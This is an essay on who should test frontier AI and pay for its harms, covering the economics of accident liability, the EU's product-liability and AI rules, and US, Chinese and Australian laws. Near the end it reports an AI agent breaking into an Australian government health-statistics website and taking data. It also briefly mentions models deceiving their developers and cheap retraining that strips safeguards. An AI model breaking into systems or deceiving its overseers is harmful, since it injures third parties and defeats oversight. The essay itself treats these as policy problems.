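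Independent evaluators from outside government could also do this work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers start hosting them now, with the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would work continuously and report publicly at least once a quarter. They would study how a company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. A company can begin without waiting for Congress, but it could also end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevented it. The public would probably learn more from these evaluators than from examiners bound by classification rules.

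### Hiring, secrecy and capture

Governments have trouble hiring people who can test frontier models, because developers compete for the same people and pay much more. ARI's scenario relies on a laboratory with special authority over hiring and pay. The medicines model is cheaper for many risks, because checking a developer's evidence and repeating a sample of tests takes fewer people than running every test. The regulator still needs some experienced testers, because someone who has never tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model will struggle to recognise when a developer has made only a half-hearted attempt.

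Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules than for the tests. The reasons for hiding test questions don't justify hiding which risks a government tests for, which officials decide, or how many models failed. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of many of the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed, which shows that a regulator can explain a decision without releasing the whole file.

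A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees. ARI (2026) proposes that government examiners do the checking at first, and that government-accredited private verifiers help only once the market is robust enough to resist capture. But government employees can be captured too. The House inquiry into the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Governments also have their own interests in AI, because an agency that wants to use a model has a reason to want it finished. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. The NSA, which judges models' hacking abilities under the executive order, also spies on foreign networks.

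The focus on national security leaves out most of the harms that ordinary users face. An examiner with a hazard scale for weapons and cyberattacks would not assess a triage assistant that underrates heart attacks or a hiring program that rejects women. But the narrow remit usefully limits what a government could do with a permanent office inside a company that millions of people rely on for information, because the November proposal would keep examiners away from content moderation and business decisions. With examiners confined to national security, regulators of medicine, banking and employment would have to judge the evidence about everyday products.

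Despite these objections, only a government can order a company to hand over a model it would rather not share, or forbid a release. Some developers accept this. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessment. Microsoft also sells products built on other companies' frontier models, so it would gain from better checks on its suppliers.

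A regulator with the power to stop a release may not use it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within months. A law could make this kind of delay less likely by blocking the release of any model that reaches a published hazard level and whose developer lacks the required safeguards, unless a named official allows the release and gives reasons in public.

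## Costs, liability and the effect of regulating only one party

A law that requires a test also determines who pays for it, and the same test can cost one party far more than another. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a rule that economists who study accidents apply to such cases. The loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whom he called the "cheapest cost avoider" and others call the "least-cost avoider". Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks the book as the most important on the theory of accident law in fifty years. The rule aims only to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, and ignores the moral grounds for holding developers responsible.

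### The least-cost avoider

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a model for triage, and it confuses two drug names. The developer could discover this for $50,000 by testing the model on a long list of drugs. If it doesn't, each hospital has to look for the fault itself. At $2,000 each, the hospitals would spend $2 million, and some would still miss it. The developer is the least-cost avoider, even though its test costs 25 times as much as one hospital's.

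Suppose that nurses at one hospital write "MS" for morphine sulphate, and the assistant reads it as multiple sclerosis. A nurse could spot this in an afternoon by comparing the assistant's summaries with the original notes, while the developer would have to study the shorthand of all 1,000 hospitals to find it. The hospital is the least-cost avoider for this fault, so the rule can make the developer responsible for some faults in a product and the hospital responsible for others.

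If bargaining cost nothing, the law would hardly matter, because the developer and the hospitals would agree that whoever could test more cheaply should do so and be paid by the others. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on the economics of accident law, explain that courts need the rule because such bargaining is usually too expensive. A thousand hospitals can't each negotiate with a developer over every fault that might exist.

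The rule is harder to apply to a fault that nobody has found yet, because who could have prevented it most cheaply depends on its cause. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask instead which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For most faults in a general-purpose model, that party is the developer. This would be even clearer if the developer kept its test results secret, because its customers would then have little information for making the comparison.

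### When both parties need to take care

Many accidents have no single least-cost avoider, because both parties have to do something. Suppose errors by the triage assistant will cost an expected $120,000 a year. The developer and the hospital can each run a test that costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of those losses. Both tests are worth running. Whether the parties run them depends on who pays for the losses that remain:

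| Who pays for the losses | Does the developer test? | Does the hospital test? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, always | Yes | No, because it gets full compensation either way |
| Each pays half | No, because it would spend $30,000 to save itself $25,000 | No, for the same reason |
| The developer, unless the hospital skipped its test | Yes | Yes, because skipping the test would cost it at least $70,000 |
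| The hospital, unless the developer skipped its test | Yes, because skipping the test would cost it at least $70,000 | Yes |

The fixed split gives the worst result, even though it looks fair. Schäfer and Schönenberger show why this holds generally. A party that bears only a fraction of a loss gains only that fraction from preventing it, so it takes too little care. Economists therefore favour rules like the last two, which make a party's share of the loss depend on whether it did its part.

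These rules require a court to know which tests each party should have run. American courts often start from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a $50,000 test that would cut the chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point saves an expected $100,000, so skipping it would be negligent. For AI the probabilities are mostly guesses, and courts will probably look at what other companies do. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), industry standards on red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits are already creating a baseline for developers.

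### What happens when a rule covers only one company

A regulator can also set a minimum level of safety directly, but must then choose which company has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this choice. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to a safety level b₀. An application developer, which the paper calls a specialist, adapts the model and raises its safety to b₁. The product earns revenue r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest.

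Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount, so doubling the improvement costs four times as much. Their profits are:

- **Developer:** U_G = d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²
- **Specialist:** U_D = (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The regulator announces any minimum levels, or floors, before the companies invest. The developer invests first and can predict how the specialist will respond. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

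The simplest case sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and splits revenue equally, so d is 0.5. With no rule, the specialist adds safety until the next increment would cost more than its half of the revenue from that increment, which happens at 0.25. The developer also contributes 0.25 for the same reason, so final safety is 0.50. The table shows the results of four possible rules. The row with a floor of 1 on the specialist alone assumes that a company stays in business if it expects to break even.

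| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

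The floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than no rule at all. Without the rule, a developer that contributed nothing would get a product with a safety of only 0.25. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the developer contributes nothing. The specialist spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245 and barely stays in business, while the developer collects its half of the revenue at no cost.

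The damage can be larger than this. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety to the level of the floor, so a floor of 0.38 would cut safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. The harmful range lies just under the level the companies would have reached on their own. A cautious regulator could easily choose a floor in that range by setting the legal minimum slightly below existing practice.

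Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the developer's share is small. In their own version of the example, the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. The developer ends up with about 88 per cent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. Weak floors on the specialist also backfired in their simulations of 49,686 cases in which companies choose performance as well as safety.

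Floors on both companies do better because each company invests too little on its own. It pays the full cost of the safety it adds, but half of the resulting revenue goes to its partner. If the two merged, they would each contribute 0.5 and reach a final safety of 1, the same levels the joint rule imposes.

They could promise each other to do this without a rule, but the specialist would have a reason to break its promise. Once the developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not go first. The joint rule acts as a commitment because neither company can break it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, although a large company may also want rules that its smaller rivals can't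 afford to follow.

A strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The two companies together also earn less than under the joint rule.

### How far to trust the model

The model contains no data from real companies, and it makes the generous assumptions that everyone can observe exactly how safe the product is and that every company obeys its floor. Evaluation is supposed to provide that knowledge, so the model assumes that the question of who should evaluate is already settled. If nobody could check the specialist's work, the joint rule would in practice bind only the developer. Safety would be 0.75, and the developer would earn less than with no rule, which would give it good reason to want its customers tested.

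The model also assumes that safer products earn more. If customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, the developer may invest nothing in safety even without a rule. In that case, a weak floor can't backfire, because there is no voluntary investment for it to reduce.

In the simple version, a unit of safety from the specialist also replaces a unit from the developer. This is plausible for some faults, such as rude answers, which an application developer can filter out. It is much less plausible for dangerous biological knowledge, which few customers could detect. If the specialist couldn't make up the shortfall, it would have to withdraw, and the developer would lose its revenue. So the developer is most tempted to cut back on safety where customers can fix the faults.

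Finally, the floors set how safe a product must be, whereas a duty to test only requires a company to find out how safe it is. New York's hiring law sets no such floor, so its problems neither confirm nor refute the model.

The numbers therefore don't apply to real policy, but the incentive does. If a law makes a developer's customers deal with a problem, the developer has less reason to deal with it first. The team that tested chatbots for Singapore's government raised the same worry about testing by developers. Any duty on deployers or application developers should therefore be added to the developer's duty. A minimum standard set just below current practice deserves particular suspicion.

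### Liability as an alternative to ordering tests

A government can encourage testing without requiring it by making companies pay for the harm their products cause. Companies then have a reason to look for faults, and they can decide for themselves which tests are worth the money. This is useful when officials know less than the companies do, as they often will with AI.

The two main forms of liability are negligence, under which a company pays for harm only if it took too little care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that the choice between them also affects how much of an activity people undertake. Suppose a company gains $100 million from a product, spends $80 million on all the precautions a court would expect, and still causes $30 million of harm. Under negligence it makes $20 million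 and carries on, although society loses $10 million. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, which would turn its profit into a $10 million loss, so it would drop the product.

Strict liability also removes one reason not to test. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts can use a company's internal safety reports to prove that it knew of a danger. A developer facing a negligence claim might therefore prefer not to have such reports. Courts can punish this by treating a failure to investigate as negligence in itself. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most of the industry didn't require them. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer that ignores warning signs is in a weaker position than the tugboat owner was.

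*Acting with AI* (2026) defends fault-based liability, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when nobody can reconstruct what happened between a person and an AI system. It adds that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs.

Hylton (2013) cites a cost-benefit analysis by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. Polinsky and Shavell argued that customers and regulators already press companies to make widely sold products safe, and that lawsuits are expensive. Their first point is weaker when an AI product harms people who didn't choose it. For example, a patient can't switch to another triage assistant. The hospital can, but it may never learn about the errors.

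### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and will apply strict liability to AI on a large scale. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service from that date. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

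The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble specifies that this includes AI systems, whether a customer installs them or uses them over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

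Several provisions affect who has a reason to test:

- **Suppliers of parts:** The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component are each liable to the victim for the full amount. The vendor of a triage assistant would answer for the whole product, and the developer of the underlying model probably for defects in the model. The developer escapes if the fault came from the vendor's design or instructions.
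- **Changes after sale:** A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that an update introduces, and for harm caused by a missing security update. A company that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer itself.
- **Undiscoverable faults:** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. If researchers had published a test that would have revealed the fault, a developer that had never heard of it would have no defence.

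The last provision gives developers a reason to keep up with research on testing. Countries may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A developer there would have to pay even for a fault that no existing test could find.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its internal test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The preamble gives the example of a product without a legally required system for logging its operation.

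Even after disclosure, a victim may find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection to the injury, for instance because the proof would require explaining how an AI system works internally. The victim then has to show only that the defect or the connection is likely. The company can still rebut all these presumptions, so a developer with thorough test records is in a better position than one with none. But the same records could also help a victim prove a defect, which may tempt some companies to keep fewer.

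The directive treats deployers much more lightly. A hospital that uses the assistant carelessly is not liable under the directive, though it may be under national negligence law. The hospital's carelessness also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. This protects patients, but it gives the hospital no reason to test the assistant unless the patient or the manufacturer can recover money from the hospital under national law.

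Many countries are late in turning the EU directive into national law. Reed Smith reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive generally can't bind private companies until it becomes national law, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

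### Where liability fails

Liability has little effect on a company that could not pay the damages. Suppose a small vendor has assets of €2 million, and its product has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would cause €50 million of injuries. The expected harm is €500,000, so a €100,000 test that would catch the fault is worth running. But the vendor can't lose more than its €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €20,000, and it saves money by skipping the test.

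The directive helps if the fault lies in a component from a richer company, because the victim can claim from that company instead. It also lets countries set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but these give no one a reason to test. Compulsory insurance could do more, since an insurer with enough money to pay might demand tests before covering the product. None of this would be enough for the extreme risks that worry governments most. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars could bankrupt a large developer and its insurer, so prevention would have to rest mainly on regulation.

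Some harms are too spread out for anyone to sue over. Thousands of applicants might miss out on an interview because of a slightly biased hiring tool, and hardly any of them would know. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a theoretical remedy in which courts multiply the damages. If only one victim in 20 brings a claim, courts could award 20 times the loss, so that the company would pay for all the harm it caused. But the directive provides only for compensation, and it doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. The rejected applicants would need another law, and so would a bank customer who lost money because a mortgage assistant misstated a penalty.

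*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. This gives both a reason to take care, but a court has to work out how much each contributed. The EU instead lets victims claim the full amount from any liable company without establishing each company's share, and the companies divide the cost afterwards.

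The directive forbids a company to limit its liability to an injured person by contract, but companies can still largely agree among themselves who finally pays. Reed Smith advises its clients to review their contract clauses on recovering costs from the other party and on indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. If a hospital has indemnified the developer, the developer may have to compensate an injured patient first but can then recover the money from the hospital.

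Such a contract can be sensible. A developer might reasonably charge less to a hospital that agrees to pay for errors caused by its own nurses' abbreviations. The directive itself lets a small software company and a manufacturer that uses its component agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover compensation from the software company. The manufacturer, which is often the richer of the two, then has more reason to test the component.

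Because large developers have more bargaining power than their customers, the risk can fall on the weakest party rather than the one that can reduce it most cheaply. A hospital that has promised to pay for faults in the underlying model can't find most of them, and the developer that could find them no longer loses money when they cause harm. A legislature could prevent this by making indemnities unenforceable for any fault that the developer could have found more cheaply than its customer. If the assistant misread "MS", the hospital would still pay, but if it confused two drug names, the developer would pay.

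## How laws divide the duty in 2026

A law on AI evaluation has to settle who must test, who judges the result, who can make a company open its system to inspection, and what happens after a failure. The table shows how laws handle these questions as of early December 2026. Several of these rules are not yet in force, and Australia's is still a plan.

| Rules | Who must test | Who judges the result | Who can compel access | What follows a failure |
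|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider of the system | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside certifier | National regulators | Correction or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The developer first, then the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines on the same scale |
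| California | Large developers, as their own published plans specify | The developer | Nobody, for the model itself | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | The developer, with a state office assessing it | Nobody, for the model itself | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Nobody in particular | The attorney general or a court, after a complaint | The same, for records | Penalties under consumer law |
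| China, chatbots and similar public services | The company offering the service | That company, then the internet regulator | The internet regulator | No launch, or suspension |
| Australia (proposed) | A government institute, besides the developer | A new regulator | The regulator | "Significant penalties", amounts not yet set |
| Britain | Nobody, under any AI-specific law | The developer | Nobody | Nothing specific to AI |

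### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) puts the main duty for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, score creditworthiness or prioritize emergency patients. The vendor of a hospital's triage assistant would be the provider, even if another company trained the model inside it.

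The provider must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, and must test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds but cannot move them after seeing the score. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, the provider does this check itself. An outside certifier, which EU law calls a "notified body", takes part mainly when the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, has not fully applied official standards, or when the AI is in a product that already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do. A certifier will examine the triage assistant if it counts as such a device; otherwise, its vendor can approve it alone.

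Providers also have some say in whether the strict rules apply to them. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is on the list, for instance because it only prepares files for a human decision. The provider must record its reasons, and a regulator can overrule it. But the regulator first has to notice that the conclusion is wrong, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows that a regulator can miss serious problems when it relies on a company's description of its own product.

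Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. If it appears dangerous, they must stop using it and alert the provider. These duties do not require a hospital to measure a system's accuracy on its own patients, the test that revealed the poor accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, and how they would respond, and then notify the regulator. A public hospital would have to do this for its triage assistant, but a private employer with a hiring tool generally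 would not. The assessment is a written forecast, and a deployer may reuse one the provider has already done.

Under the Act, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would take on all the provider's duties, including testing.

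The final text partly meets the objection that Cobbe and colleagues raised to the draft. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A large AI company can put that exclusion in its standard terms, and the hospital would then have to test the system with no right to the company's help.

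### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Almost none of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

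The delay will outlast those dates for some products. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could avoid the testing rules for years, while a rival that launches a month later could not. This rewards companies for launching early and for leaving a product unimproved. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

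*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment withdrew no duty that already applied and added two banned practices. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Europe postponed the rules for everyday systems such as hiring tools, while the rules for frontier models went ahead on schedule.

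### Frontier models in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025 the Act has placed separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. They must tell the companies that build on their models what the models can do and where they fail, though developers of free and open-source models are largely exempt. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

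The Act does not require developers to involve outsiders, but the Code of Practice does. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to show developers one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against them, which is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

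Most leading Western developers signed the code, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the Act in some other way, but nothing obliges it to use outside evaluators. Signatories also choose their own evaluators and agree terms with them, which preserves the incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is understandable, given how few organisations can do the work, but a developer can make its search more likely to fail by paying badly or offering poor access.

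From 2 August 2026, the AI Office can check the results by running its own evaluation of a model (*Article 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It may do so if a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office may appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

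The European AI Office has powers that the British and American institutes lack, but those powers are only four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can still launch a model in Europe on its own judgement, without the office's approval, and the office can intervene afterwards.

The EU's rules are weak on companies that retrain someone else's model, because they depend on how much computing power the retraining uses, and some of the most dangerous changes need little. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A small firm might strip out a model's safeguards with 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of that. It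 would not count as the provider of a new model, and if it sold the result as an ordinary chatbot, it would have no duty under the high-risk rules either.

### California's "trust but verify"

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks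 from its internal use of its models.

The law requires a company to follow its own framework but does not list tests that the company must run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises five tests and runs four has therefore broken the law, while one that promises two and runs both has complied, although the first knows more about its model. A careful lawyer would advise both to promise less. Publishing the frameworks discourages this because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them, but the law sets no minimum for these readers to enforce.

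Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the basis for it so that public bodies can check their claims.

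The "trust" in "trust but verify" rests on developers' knowledge of their systems, which supports letting them design the tests but not judge the results. The law provides less verification than the slogan suggests. California can read documents, receive incident reports and hear from whistleblowers, whom the law protects, but it cannot demand to test a model. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they give the reason and keep the full version for five years. An official who read only the published text would therefore see less than METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

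A July 2025 draft of the bill would have filled some of this gap by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in September.

Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The request about incidents matters more than it may seem, because the law's reporting rule is narrow. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent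 that broke into a government website and hurt nobody would probably fall outside it.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. One writer now works at Anthropic and an adviser works at OpenAI, both of which the law regulates. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The report discloses these moves, which illustrate how few people know the subject well enough to write, enforce or comply with the rules.

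### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough test result would have had a legal consequence. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to that of SB 53.

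New York's law still differs from California's in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, while California usually allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience questioning reluctant companies. If the office builds up a technical staff, New York could come closer to real verification than California has, although neither state has the power to test models.

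### Colorado's attempt to split the duty

Colorado tried to divide the work between developers and deployers. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers would each have had to take reasonable care to protect those people from discrimination by the system.

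The developer had to give its customers documents explaining how it had evaluated the system for performance and discrimination. The deployer had to assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of these duties unless they trained the system on their own data. If a company did its part, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care. Economists would recognise this design, which tied each party's liability to its own duties.

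The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts in January 2027.

The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Developers must tell customers about a system's intended uses, known limits and significant changes. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain unfavorable decisions and offer a human review. If someone wins a discrimination claim, the developer and the deployer can each be liable in proportion to its fault. The state thus still requires the parties to share information but no longer requires most of the testing that would have produced it, so a developer that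 has never measured how its system treats women has no known limit to report on that point.

Colorado's retreat is weak evidence about shared duties in general, because nobody ever had to comply with the original law. Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about it on the day he signed it, long before xAI sued. The episode does show that a split duty is politically vulnerable, since it gives software companies and every large employer, bank and landlord a common reason to oppose it, while a law like SB 53 affects only a handful of companies.

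### Congress and the states

Congress could also override any of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so overriding one still requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

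Other federal bills would add duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The draft SAFE AI Act in the House would go further and let officials block a release.

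A federal law that overrode SB 53 and required testing instead would increase scrutiny. One that overrode it and added nothing would leave American developers with the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 and whatever they chose to publish.

### China's pass mark

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment before launch, and to file its algorithm with the authorities, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

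A technical standard from February 2024 describes the test in unusual detail. The company, or a firm it hires, prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

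The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, decides whether to accept the filing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the regulator's officials also put questions to the models. The regulator can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and can order it to suspend a service.

On paper, this is the clearest division of tasks in the table, because the state designs the test and sets the pass mark, the company collects the evidence, and an official makes the decision. But a clear division does not guarantee that anyone tests for the right things. The first items on the list concern political content, and a model could score 100 per cent and still be able to break into a power company's network. The process also lacks public participation and open debate about what to test for, which Weidinger and colleagues regard as a condition of legitimate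 thresholds.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and took information. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

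The Australian government had already assigned a new Office of AI to draft AI standards in July and expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. After the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that a dedicated regulator would enforce the standards against any frontier developer that wants to operate in the country.

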